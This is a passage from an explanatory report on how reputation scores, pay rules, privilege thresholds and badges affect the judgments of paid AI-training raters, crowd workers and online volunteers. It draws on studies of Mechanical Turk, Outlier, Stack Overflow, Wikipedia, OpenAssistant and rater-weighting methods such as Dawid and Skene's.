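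In a second proofreading experiment, some workers could earn a bonus by finding five mistakes, and others by finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. There were only 20 mistakes, so the two targets were nearly the same, but workers with the vaguer target found 1.9 more on average. In AI training, raters who don't know how their graders judge them might also work harder.

Bonuses helped when they were large enough and workers could realistically earn them. Workers who could earn a dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. A five-cent bonus had little effect, and a target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Paying everyone the extra dollar worked about as well as the 75% target but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

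Bonuses also helped workers spot differences between pictures, but they had little or no effect on copying out handwriting or transcribing heavily accented speech. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more mistakes, at a rate of 0.42 per extra minute, while those who spent longer on the handwriting and speech tasks did no better. Ho and colleagues suggest that buyers first run a small trial to see whether workers who take longer do better work.

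Rating chatbot answers probably includes some tasks where extra effort improves the rating and others where it makes little difference. A rater who spends longer checking the facts in a long answer will usually find more errors. A rater deciding which of two condolence messages is kinder may soon settle on an opinion, and a bonus for the "right" choice would then reward changing the answer more than thinking further.

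### Avoiding tasks that might bring a rejection

McInnis and colleagues invited 391 American workers to comment on Mechanical Turk's terms of use, then studied the 437 comments, out of 1,092, that dealt with rejected work. Workers accepted that careless work deserved rejection, but they objected to losing pay and reputation because of a faulty form, unclear instructions or a buyer who wouldn't answer their questions.

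To protect themselves, workers avoided buyers who were new or had no reviews on outside sites, and preferred short, simple tasks with clear standards. One said that a rejection after 25 minutes of work was "pretty rough". Workers also consulted Turkopticon, where they rated buyers for fairness and prompt payment. One complained that many people put in hours of work and that "much of that work is research into avoiding unfair rejections".

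Some of this caution also affected how workers did their tasks. One worker used a character counter and wrote 50 characters more than the minimum, to be sure it was enough. McInnis and colleagues argue that such habits lead people to aim for work that will be accepted instead of good work.

The comments came from people the researchers had asked about the site's rules, and they can't show how many tasks workers skipped. Gaikwad and colleagues provide some experimental support. They gave 40 workers fifteen minutes to earn as much as they could, with a bonus equal to their earnings from accepted work. When the task list showed how often each buyer rejected workers with similar ratings, the workers considered this when choosing tasks. In a separate test, 12 buyers judged whether to accept titles workers had written. Buyers who knew that workers would see their rejection rates decided correctly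 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others.

In another survey, workers said they preferred reliable, reasonable payments to very high but uncertain ones. Offering more money may therefore not be enough to attract cautious workers to a difficult task. In AI training, the hard comparisons could go to newcomers who can't be choosy, or to people who care little about their scores.

### Did workers also change their answers?

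An earlier experiment, which Ho and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing conformity. Researchers compared fourteen ways of motivating paid workers to analyse written or visual material. Four of these used small payments tied to performance, presented as either rewards or punishments. Some payments depended on matching known answers, and others on agreeing with other workers. Of these four methods, only the punishment for disagreeing with others made a clear difference, although no more than three cents was at stake.

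The same experiment found that workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond, with money at stake. The questions had correct answers, and other workers' responses were a useful guide to those answers. On a question of taste, the same instruction would encourage workers to conform. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a worker looked again and noticed a mistake or guessed what the majority would say.

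Some workers also appear to misreport facts about themselves. In the 2014 approval-rate experiment, 36% of workers whose recorded approval rate was below 95% said it was above 95%. In the survey about payments, workers reported frequently lying on demographic questions. Some may have wanted to qualify for studies and others to protect their privacy. These findings don't show that workers would misreport an opinion to protect a rating.

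The approval rate screened out at least the worst of the careless workers, and the proofreading experiment is good evidence that the possibility of rejection made people try harder. The evidence for avoidance is weaker but hard to dismiss, because workers described it in detail and had obvious reasons for it. Both effects can occur in the same person. A worker who reads every instruction to avoid a rejection may, for the same reason, skip an ambiguous task or give the answer the buyer seems to want. This caution is mostly useful to a company that wants spelling corrected, but the skipped tasks and the answers meant to please are a problem for a company that wants honest opinions about chatbots.

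### Does the rate still mean anything when workers can use AI?

The experiments on attention and effort predate chatbots that can fill in a survey. In 2014, a worker who noticed the question about a fatal heart attack was probably reading the rest of the survey too. Workers can now use a chatbot to catch that question. Someone who uses a chatbot for every task may have an excellent approval rate, as long as buyers like the results and don't recognise that a chatbot produced them. The rate would then be evidence that the worker delivers acceptable text, but not that a person formed the judgment.

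Moss states flatly in *How Can You Get High-Quality Data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk* that the site's reputation system does not work. Moss was writing for CloudResearch, which sells access to workers it has screened itself and so had an interest in that conclusion. Marketplaces that still use approval rates still face this problem. To find out whether a 99% approval rate still identifies careful people, a researcher would have to repeat the 2014 comparison with tasks that reveal whether a person or a chatbot answered.

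## What happens when the people who train AI models are scored?

Raters who train AI models skip tasks, hurry through others and sometimes hand the work to a chatbot. Some of them are probably protecting their scores, but short time limits, low pay and poor instructions would cause much of the same behaviour. No public study appears to have isolated the effect of a reputation score on the preferences raters report. The public evidence comes mostly from journalists, labour groups and the suppliers' own websites.

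### How do suppliers grade raters?

AI companies often hire raters through suppliers. Mercor supplies some of the contractors who work on ChatGPT, and GlobalLogic and Telus employ people who rate Google's products. Scale AI's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group that has filed complaints against Scale AI.

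Applicants to Outlier verify their identity and then their skills. Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs*, a help page hosted on a Zendesk demonstration site rather than Outlier's own, says software scores the assessment tasks and people below the quality threshold can't continue on the project. To protect the integrity of the test, Outlier allows no retakes and won't tell people which answers fell short. Applicants who expect to disagree with the answer key on a borderline item therefore have one chance to guess what its author thought.

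Once raters start work, other raters grade them. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) mentions a "peer-to-peer reviewing process" and a trial in which raters could ask for more context on the feedback they received. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, gives the fullest account of what such grading is like for raters. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers, recruited through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of them. Because of this recruitment method, people with complaints may be overrepresented. The sample also includes content moderators and writers, who don't necessarily rate AI answers.

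One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down the worker's response. Managers often preferred not to deal with appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more good work. As with an approval rate, it can take many good marks to offset one undeserved bad one, and the safest way to get good marks is to choose tasks on which reviewers seldom disagree.

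A worker in Texas for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, said that raters had to be 97% accurate, although they got almost no training and the written guidance didn't cover the range of AI responses they had to rate. Suppose a company checks 100 of a rater's tasks. Ninety are clear, and the rater gets each one right 99% of the time. The other ten are judgement calls, and the rater's honest opinion matches the reviewer's 70% of the time. This rater would reach 97% only about 43% of the time. Learning the reviewer's taste well enough to match 90% of the judgement calls would raise the chance to about 88%.

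Good scores can also bring more work. Scale AI gives priority projects and extra support to members of its Oracle Program, whom it describes as consistently delivering high-quality, reliable work. Outlier advertises "quality-based rewards". *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, summarises a study of Outlier by the research group DiPLab and the collective Reversing.Works. The two groups drew on 35 interviews and found that an automated system assigns tasks using data on workers' performance and behaviour. A rater could therefore lose income because of a low score without anyone telling them.

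That study also accuses Outlier of tracking its workers unlawfully, as do noyb's complaints. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that Scale AI rejected the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November 2026.

### Can raters protect a score they don't understand?

In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of workers thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Raters who can't predict what a reviewer wants can still take precautions that would help under almost any standard, such as finishing on time and avoiding unusual tasks.

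These workers have reason to be cautious. In the same survey, 31% said that a company had suspended them, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker, who regained access after three months because a manager stepped in, concluded that automated flagging had caused the suspension. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. One contractor in India earned roughly $20 to $30 for about three days of comparing pairs of AI answers. Outlier then suspended the account for a breach of policy, without paying the contractor or giving a proper explanation.

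These are the workers' accounts. A company may have a good reason for staying silent, since an explanation could help cheats avoid detection. A project can also disappear for reasons unrelated to quality. Outlier's help page doesn't explain individual cases, but it lists common causes: the tasks have run out, the worker has reached a limit, or Outlier has matched the worker to something new.

Unexplained removals increase the pressure to conform only if raters believe that better scores would protect them. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people lost their jobs at random, whether their work was good or bad. Suppose a rater would earn another $1,000 by staying on a project. If the rater expects a 20% chance of removal when honest and a 10% chance when conforming, conforming raises their expected earnings by $100. If the chance is 30% either way, conforming doesn't raise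 their expected earnings, even though the job is less secure.

Some raters may lose work for reasons unrelated to their ratings. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Raters who fear this might keep quiet about a bad rating guide even if nobody scores them.

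### Are raters protecting their scores or their pay?

In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of these said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week.

This is the survey's clearest sign that raters choose tasks partly according to how companies measure them. But they may be protecting their pay, because pay rules give them a reason to skip long tasks even if nobody records their speed. A Telus worker explained that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns only five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, which some Telus workers earned, that comes to $7 an hour for the time worked. At Outlier, the usual limit was about twenty minutes, and workers who went over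 it got half pay, according to interviews IrpiMedia describes. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that on some projects they got nothing if they hadn't finished after an extra period at a lower rate.

A generous time limit would not remove all the pressure to work fast. Outlier shows a batch of tasks to several workers at once, and each task goes to whoever clicks on it first. Workers aren't paid while they wait for the next batch. A former Outlier worker, whom IrpiMedia calls Clara, said she finished each task as fast as she could because other people would otherwise take the rest.

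Speed can also affect whether raters get future work. A worker for Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, recalled a manager's warning: "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A record of completion times therefore also serves as a reputation, and a rater who skips a long answer to protect it is rating strategically. A company could test whether raters skip long tasks to protect their pay or their speed record by paying for all the time worked while still recording speed. If raters then stopped skipping long tasks, they had probably been protecting their pay.

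Workers may also skip tasks because they are poorly trained. Only 13% of those surveyed said they never got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Skipping may be the most honest choice for someone who doesn't understand a medical question. Google used to encourage its AI raters to skip tasks when they lacked the necessary expertise. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead, which made it harder both to avoid risky tasks and to admit ignorance.

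Some pay rules favour a particular answer. Another former Outlier worker had two hours to provoke an AI into failing, and would be paid nothing if it didn't. A worker with five minutes left has a strong incentive to call a borderline response a failure. The former worker described this pressure but did not admit to any false reports. A false report made under it would be strategic, but removing the rater's score would not prevent it, because the motive would be pay.

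### Why do raters hand their work to AI?

One of OpenAI's contractors told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the surest way to lose the job quickly. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which replied that it hires experts for their judgement and that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. Mercor also said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes people from a project immediately once it confirms they used AI.

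A contractor who admitted using AI shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had wanted "a little boost" and found no joy in the job. Boredom or exhaustion explains this better than a wish to protect a score, since using a forbidden tool puts the job at risk. But a rater might also use AI to meet a time target or to produce answers that reviewers will accept.

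Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and very fast work. They are told to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. Their instructions prohibit detection software as unreliable. Reviewers also may not tell raters why they suspect them, because that would make cheating easier to hide. Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them, and one contractor says the answer is usually yes.

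An honest rater who works fast and writes polished prose may therefore have reason to slow down, which wastes time but need not change any ratings. Cheating on the ratings themselves is harder to detect, because most of the clues are in written comments and a choice between answers A and B contains no prose. If a rater let a chatbot choose and then wrote the comments unaided, reviewers would have little evidence of it, and the reward model would learn the chatbot's preference as if it were the rater's.

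Bored or hostile raters can spoil ratings without using AI. The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response had felt guilty about the work and wanted to sabotage the models. The contractor also doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. If 70% of raters prefer A and one rater in a hundred reverses every choice, A's share falls only to 69.6%. But the effect grows if many raters reason this way. A score could help by identifying people who answer at random.

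### What happened when checks were weak?

Scale AI's work for Google shows the risk of a supplier checking too little. In June 2025, *Inc.* reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that needed specialists to help train Google's AI. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that many of these contributors were still paid. Some of those whom Scale AI caught came back by using software that hid their location.

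A former manager in charge of approving the work said nobody checked whether contributors had the required degrees. The manager also described the team that assigned workers as "dumping" 800 spammers into one group, where they spammed every task. Supervisors were told to use ZeroGPT to look for AI-written text, the kind of detection tool that OpenAI's reviewers may not use.

Scale AI told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the former contractors, because a company can pay for bad work and filter it out later. The public accounts don't show how much spam, if any, reached Google.

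These contributors had little reason to protect a reputation. They could submit nonsense, collect the money and return under another identity if they lost access. Suppose a nonsense answer takes one minute, an honest one takes twenty, and both pay the same unless a reviewer catches the nonsense. Even if reviewers reject nine in ten nonsense answers, twenty minutes of spam earns twice as much as one honest answer. A score that follows people from task to task could make spam unprofitable, but only if they can't easily get a new account.

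Some of Scale AI's countermeasures were based on where people lived. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A careful rater in Kenya could not avoid such a ban by doing better work, but might get around it by using an account from another country.

### Can someone buy a good reputation?

People openly offer approved accounts for sale, although it isn't clear how many of the offers are genuine. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members whose organiser claimed to offer verified Outlier accounts ready for work. One seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid, then paid another $30 when the seller asked for it. When the seller demanded $50 more, they refused, and they never received an account.

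The evidence that people rent accounts is stronger. The reporters posed as the owner of an account and advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Several people in Kenya replied. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the previous week and said its owner gave him half the earnings. Another provided images of projects he had worked on through an Italian account. They got around Outlier's location checks by routing their internet traffic through home connections in the right country.

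A company may then believe that a Canadian who passed its tests is choosing between the answers when a different person in Kenya is doing it. That person may be just as capable, perhaps more so, but the company can no longer tell whose opinions it is collecting or whether one person is behind several accounts. One man who claimed to manage a team of workers said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

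Raters also have less reason to protect an account they can replace cheaply. If the account for sale had been real and paid $35 an hour, the buyer would have recovered the initial $70 in two hours. An honest rater working under their own name could lose much more from a suspension, because they can't legitimately start again under another identity. A strict score might therefore put more pressure on honest raters than on the people it is meant to exclude.

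People who rent an account still have reason to work carefully, since both they and the owner lose income if Outlier closes it. The man with the Canadian account said that the quality of the work was what mattered, because poor work led to suspensions. Outlier didn't directly say whether it could be sure who performed its tasks. It told the reporters that everyone must pass an identity check before starting work, and that it uses fraud detection, investigates suspicious accounts promptly and deactivates them when necessary.

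### How could a company isolate the effect of the score?

A company would first have to allow for how much each rater stands to lose. Workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $435 in weekly pay. Forty-five percent had no other job. By contrast, bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists at firms such as Mercor and Outlier. A specialist who loses ten hours of such work gives up $1,500, but may find that income easier to replace than someone who pays the rent from a $15-an-hour job. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research on European data workers in which only about 8% depended on this work as their main source of income. The pressure to protect a score probably varies a great deal, even among people who do the same task.

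The company could then give the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups, with the same pay, instructions and time limits. It would tell one group that reviewers will score all their choices, and the other that reviewers will score only their factual checks, not their judgements of taste. Both groups would still have a reason to work carefully. If the first group chose the answers reviewers usually favour on questions of taste more often than the second group did, the scoring would be the likely cause.

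The company would need about 1,600 raters in each group, each rating one pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in those choices. A project with ten thousand contractors could easily provide them. After raters submitted their own choices, the company could also ask how they expected reviewers to answer, to see whether those who moved toward the reviewers' view had predicted that view.

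## Do privilege thresholds change how volunteers behave?

Thresholds and badges make some volunteers contribute more, but there is little evidence about whether they make people's judgments worse. On Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange site for programmers, about a fifth of the members who earned a demanding voting badge voted much more as they approached it and nearly stopped once they had it. The researchers counted the votes but didn't check the quality of the extra ones.

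Designers usually offer the reward because they want the extra activity, but they don't want people to vote on posts they haven't read or make pointless edits. Counts of votes and edits go up whether or not the activity is useful.

### How does Stack Exchange's ladder work?

New Stack Overflow members start with one point of reputation. According to the site's *What is reputation?*, they gain 10 points when someone upvotes one of their questions or answers, 15 when someone accepts their answer, and 2 when someone approves an edit they suggested. They lose 2 points when someone downvotes one of their posts. Members can earn at most 200 points a day from upvotes and suggested edits, according to the help page *How does reputation work?* Accepted answers don't count toward the limit, nor do bounties, which are points that one member offers another for a good answer.

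More points unlock more powers. The larger sites still use most of the thresholds listed in Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), while smaller sites have lower ones, which Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing itself, sets out:

| Power | Larger sites | Smaller sites |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote and flag posts | 15 | 15 |
| Downvote | 125 | 125 |
| Review newcomers' posts | 500 | 350 |
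| Edit other people's posts without approval | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Vote to close or reopen questions | 3,000 | 500 |
| Use moderator tools and vote to delete questions | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Two upvotes give a newcomer the power to upvote. Because of the daily limit, someone who relies on upvotes needs at least 15 days to reach 3,000 points and at least 50 to reach 10,000.

Members earn these points mainly by writing, but many of the powers involve judging what others write. Voting earns no points, so the system gives members little reason to vote with the majority. It does discourage honest downvotes on answers, because the voter loses a point for each one. A member with exactly 125 points who downvotes an answer also loses the power to downvote. Members who want to protect their points would avoid downvoting bad answers, much as a paid rater might skip a risky comparison.

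Members disagree about whether this penalty for downvoting does more harm than good. In a discussion hosted by Stack Overflow (2025), one member argued that it discourages people from downvoting unhelpful answers. Others replied that it limits revenge and stops people from downvoting answers that compete with their own. Another member pointed out that thresholds can also encourage false praise. Someone who answers a newcomer's question could upvote the newcomer's posts until the newcomer has the 15 points needed to upvote the answer, which would earn the answerer 10 points. The member gave no evidence that people were doing this.

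### What happened when Stack Overflow lowered the first steps?

Stack Overflow has recently opened several of its lower privileges to all registered users. Stack Overflow's *A new look for comments* (2025) announced that they could comment on any post, which had required 50 points. Stack Overflow (2026) also removed the 20-point requirement for public chat rooms.

The company also gave members below the voting thresholds five "free votes" a week, and made the feature permanent in October 2025. Members with fewer than 15 points can use these to vote up or down, and those with 15 to 124 points can use them to vote down. A free vote changes a post's displayed score but not its author's reputation, so newcomers can express an opinion without being able to raise a friend's reputation. Members cast roughly 1,000 to 1,200 free upvotes and 100 to 200 free downvotes a day.

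Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) says that reputation requirements once helped keep out spam and troublemakers but now discourage new members from contributing. Many established members disagreed and expected a lot of spam.

Figures from an earlier trial support some of their concern. In Stack Overflow's *Further experimentation with comment reputation requirements*, a staff member reported results from letting people with 2 to 49 points comment on any post. Members flagged 6.7% of these people's comments, compared with 2.4% of comments by people with 50 points or more. Deletion rates were closer, at 15.1% and 12.9%. People in both groups deleted just over 8% of their own comments, so others deleted about 7% of comments by the lower-reputation group and 4.5% of those by the higher-reputation group.

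This suggests that the old threshold kept out some unwanted comments, but not that it made anyone comment more carefully. People with 50 points had more experience, and the site may already have discouraged those who wrote poor posts. The most common reason for flagging a comment was that it was no longer needed, which can be true of a sensible comment. Nearly half of the newcomers' comments were on their own posts, where the old rule already let them comment. To find out whether the threshold changes behaviour, Stack Overflow would have to follow the same people before and after they reached it.

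### Do people do more as a badge gets closer?

Badges are a better place to look for changes in the same person's behavior. Members earn a badge, shown on their profile, by completing a set number of actions. It brings status but usually no new power, so it may affect behavior differently from a privilege. *Vote up*, a Stack Exchange help page, lists several badges for voting, including one for using all 40 daily votes.

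Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, developed a model of how people respond to such rewards. Each person has a preferred mix of activities, such as asking, answering, voting and doing things away from the site. A person can shift toward the activity that earns a badge, but finds it increasingly unpleasant to move further from the preferred mix. At each step, the person chooses the mix x that gives the largest value of

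value of badges already earned + θ × expected future value − ‖x − p‖²

Here p is the preferred mix and θ is the chance that the person will still be using the site after the next action. The last term is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix. It adds up the squared differences between the chosen and preferred shares of each activity.

Suppose a member prefers to spend 20% of actions on voting and has a 1% chance of leaving permanently after each action. Voting 30% of the time instead would reduce the member's utility by 0.02 units per action, and earning the badge is worth 10 units. With 50 votes to go, the member does best by voting 21% of the time. This rises to 27% with ten votes to go and 30% for the final vote. A distant badge has less influence because the member may leave before earning it. Once the member has the badge, voting returns to 20%.

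Anderson and colleagues compared their model with the behaviour of several million Stack Overflow users. As predicted, people did more of the rewarded activity as they approached a badge, especially when they were close to it. This effect, which the researchers call steering, changed both users' mix of activities and their overall participation, and it was stronger for some badges than others. The model also suggests that designers should often make badges surprisingly hard to earn, because a badge stops motivating people once they have it.

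These results describe users as a group, and a later study found that most individuals didn't behave this way. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) studied 6,916 people who earned Stack Overflow's Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. To earn the badge, a person must vote on 600 questions, and at least a quarter of their votes must be on questions. The researchers looked at how many questions each person voted on per day in the five weeks before and after earning it.

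| Group | Share of badge earners | Voting on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly steered | 20.9% | Rose sharply before the badge, then fell almost to zero |
| Not steered | 41.8% | Showed no real change |
| Everyone else | 37.3% | Fitted neither pattern clearly |

At the peak, the strongly steered members cast about 15 more question votes a day than they otherwise would have. Their voting later fell below its earlier level, whereas Anderson and colleagues' model predicts only a return to that level. The badge may therefore have brought forward some votes that they would have cast later. Hoernle and colleagues assumed in their model that a badge could only raise activity beforehand and lower it afterwards, so they could not have detected the opposite pattern. But they did not assume that the drop would be so large or that so many people would show no effect.

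They also found a statistical reason why earlier researchers may have overestimated steering. People are more likely to reach a badge on a busy day, even if they don't know the badge exists. If a person's daily votes have mean μ and variance σ², and the badge requires many votes, the expected number on the day it arrives is

μ + σ²/μ

Suppose a volunteer casts 2 votes on half of all days and 10 on the other half, at random. The average is 6 a day, but the expected number on the day the volunteer earns the badge is about 8.7. An analyst who sees only the average for each day before and after the badge could mistake this bump for extra effort. Hoernle and colleagues call it phantom steering.

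In a survey of 70 Stack Overflow users, about 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, while half wanted to increase their reputation. Only 13% of those who voted said that badges motivated their votes. Respondents may be reluctant to admit that they vote to earn badges, but their answers fit the finding that badges influence a minority of users.

People who earned the Electorate badge made up 0.18% of all voters but cast 38.4% of all votes. If some of them voted carelessly to finish sooner, they could have had a disproportionately large effect on the site's ratings.

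Neither study tested whether people judged posts less carefully as they approached a badge. Anderson and colleagues measured changes in what people did and how much, while Hoernle and colleagues measured the number of question votes. A researcher could ask experts to judge posts without seeing their scores, then check whether the steered members agreed with the experts less often as they neared the badge. A drop in agreement would suggest that members were judging less carefully, not just voting more.

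### How do people game points and edit counts?

Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, looked for abuse by reading discussions on two sites where members talk about the rules. They found six kinds of gaming:

- voting rings, in which members upvote one another
- bounty gaming, such as giving a bounty to a friend whose answer is not the best
- revenge voting, in which someone downvotes a person's posts to get even
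- badge hunting, such as answering terrible questions to earn a badge for a popular answer to an unpopular question
- edit gaming, in which people make trivial edits for two points each
- closing rings, in which members are suspected of working together to close someone's posts

People who game the system by editing for points make more edits without much benefit to anyone. One member complained that many people were "simply making small and meaningless changes for the reputation". Stack Overflow limits this by capping the points each person can earn from suggested edits at 1,000. But a person could still reach 500 points with 250 approved trivial edits, and so gain the power to review newcomers' posts without having written a question or an answer.

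The other kinds mostly distort judgments. A friend who awards a bounty to the wrong answer, or upvotes a poor one to help its author earn a badge, misleads other readers about the answer's quality. The person who gains reputation may not be the one who casts the dishonest vote. Revenge voting is also dishonest, but it isn't always strategic rating, because the voter wants to hurt someone and may not be trying to gain points.

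It is hard to tell how common this gaming was. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for "voting ring", found 8,551 posts, and randomly sampled 1,697 of them. Of these, 74 (about 4%) described a form of gaming, which doesn't show what share of members do it. The researchers concluded that voting rings were the most common kind because people discussed them most, but a search for "voting ring" would favour that result.

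Another part of the study gives a rough idea of how often the site cancelled suspicious votes. The researchers picked 100 members at random from those whose reputation had risen by more than the average between September and December 2018. Seven had lost or regained points because Stack Overflow reversed votes or deleted a voter's account. This is a poor estimate of cheating, because some of the seven may have been innocent and other members may have cheated without being caught. A reader who upvotes many of one person's posts out of enthusiasm, or downvotes them in revenge, can trigger a reversal.

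Since 2016, Wikipedia has automatically given extended-confirmed status to editors with at least 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old, according to its *Extended confirmed definition* (2025). Editors need this status to edit some articles, according to Wikipedia's *Rough guide to extended confirmed protection*. Administrators can also grant it by hand, usually to a second account belonging to someone who already has it.

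The automatic rule counts edits without grading them, so correcting a comma counts as much toward the threshold as writing a new section. An editor who wants the status as soon as possible needs about 17 edits a day for 30 days, and can reach that number by adding and removing spaces or splitting one correction into several edits. Wikipedia's guidelines treat such padding as gaming the system, and administrators can remove the status from editors who do it. Wikipedians evidently saw padding as a problem, but the guidelines don't show how many editors do it.

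One advantage of an edit count over points that depend on other people's votes is that it gives editors little reason to conform, since they can reach 500 edits without pleasing anyone. Stack Exchange's points encourage people to write what others will like, which usually improves the posts but can discourage correct answers that are unpopular. If an AI company promoted raters after 500 completed comparisons, the raters would have a reason to hurry, but not to guess what the majority thinks. Counting only comparisons that matched the majority would give them a reason to do both.

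In May 2025, a Wikipedia editor proposed keeping the 500-edit requirement but raising the waiting period to 90 days. A longer wait would make the status less useful to someone who wants to join a current dispute. It would not make trivial edits any harder, and it would reduce the pace needed to qualify by the end of the wait to fewer than six edits a day.

### What happened when an AI project gave volunteers points?

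OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build a free chatbot and the data needed to train it. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) published 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers wrote prompts, answered them as if they were the chatbot, labelled messages for spam and quality, and ranked competing answers. The project collected these ratings specifically for AI training, unlike Stack Overflow's votes.

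Volunteers earned points for completing tasks and rose through levels as their points accumulated. The website ranked them on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Much of the score for an answer came later and depended on other people. It rose if they ranked the answer highly, and could fall if they voted it down or agreed that it was spam. Writers therefore had a reason to write what raters would like, including flattery or confident mistakes that raters failed to notice. People who cared about the leaderboard also had a reason to finish rating tasks quickly.

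Volunteers favoured easy work despite the points. Writing a prompt earned fewer points than writing an answer, but it was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which prompts to use. In the published data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted only of a prompt waiting to be chosen. Many volunteers said they enjoyed writing answers most, so the imbalance was probably due more to effort than to interest. A larger difference in points might have led more people to write answers.

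The project also needed other defences against spam. It automatically removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed reports of other problems. Moderators could also see a leaderboard called the "Trollboard", which ranked people by the negative labels, reports and downvotes they had received. Kilcher and colleagues considered it effective because it helped a few moderators find likely troublemakers among thousands of volunteers. But they acknowledged that some people might still have used automated tools to submit messages.

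Kilcher and colleagues report how much people contributed, but not whether the leaderboard increased the total or made the ratings worse. The project could have measured either effect by hiding the points from a random group of volunteers. It could then have compared how many tasks each group completed and how often people in each group gave the same ranking when they saw the same answers again a few weeks later.

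A small number of "power users" supplied a large share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warned that this could bias it. Leaderboards may increase such an imbalance by encouraging the most active people to do even more. Suppose 5% of volunteers provide half of all rankings, and 80% of their rankings favour longer answers, compared with 50% of everyone else's. Longer answers would then win 65% of the recorded comparisons, but only 51.5% if every volunteer contributed equally. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn to favour length even if every volunteer had ranked honestly and carefully.

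## What happens when past agreement decides whose ratings count?

Giving more influence to raters who usually agree with the final answer works well when questions have right answers and most raters are honest. But it lets raters earn influence on easy questions and use it on contested ones. X's Community Notes ignores raters who disagree with the outcome too often, and in one simulation this safeguard failed once about 12% of raters were trying to suppress helpful notes.

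### How much should a good rater's vote count?

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for combining answers from people of unknown accuracy without an answer key. A simple version starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct and calculates how often each rater gave that answer. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who matched the majority more often. The new answers change the estimates of each rater's accuracy, so the method repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

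For questions with two possible answers, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct, and a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A. A is then nine times as likely as B, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. If raters make their mistakes independently, their weights add up:

| Raters who agree with each other | Weight of each | Total |
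|---|---|---|
| One who is right 90% of the time | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Two who are right 70% of the time | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Five who are right 60% of the time | 0.41 | 2.03 |

The 90% rater outvotes either group, although the group of five comes close. If the 90% rater chooses A and all five choose B, the chance that A is correct is only 54%.

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so the method treats the second rater's vote for A as evidence for B. This makes sense if the rater has misread the scale. But if the question is which of two chatbot answers is kinder, the rater may sincerely hold a minority view, and the method would count it as support for the opposite view.

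Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain that Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a table of errors for each rater. The table might show, for example, that a rater recognises most harmless answers but misses half of the harmful ones. Someone who calls every answer harmless gets no weight, however often they are right, because their vote would be the same whether the answer was harmless or harmful.

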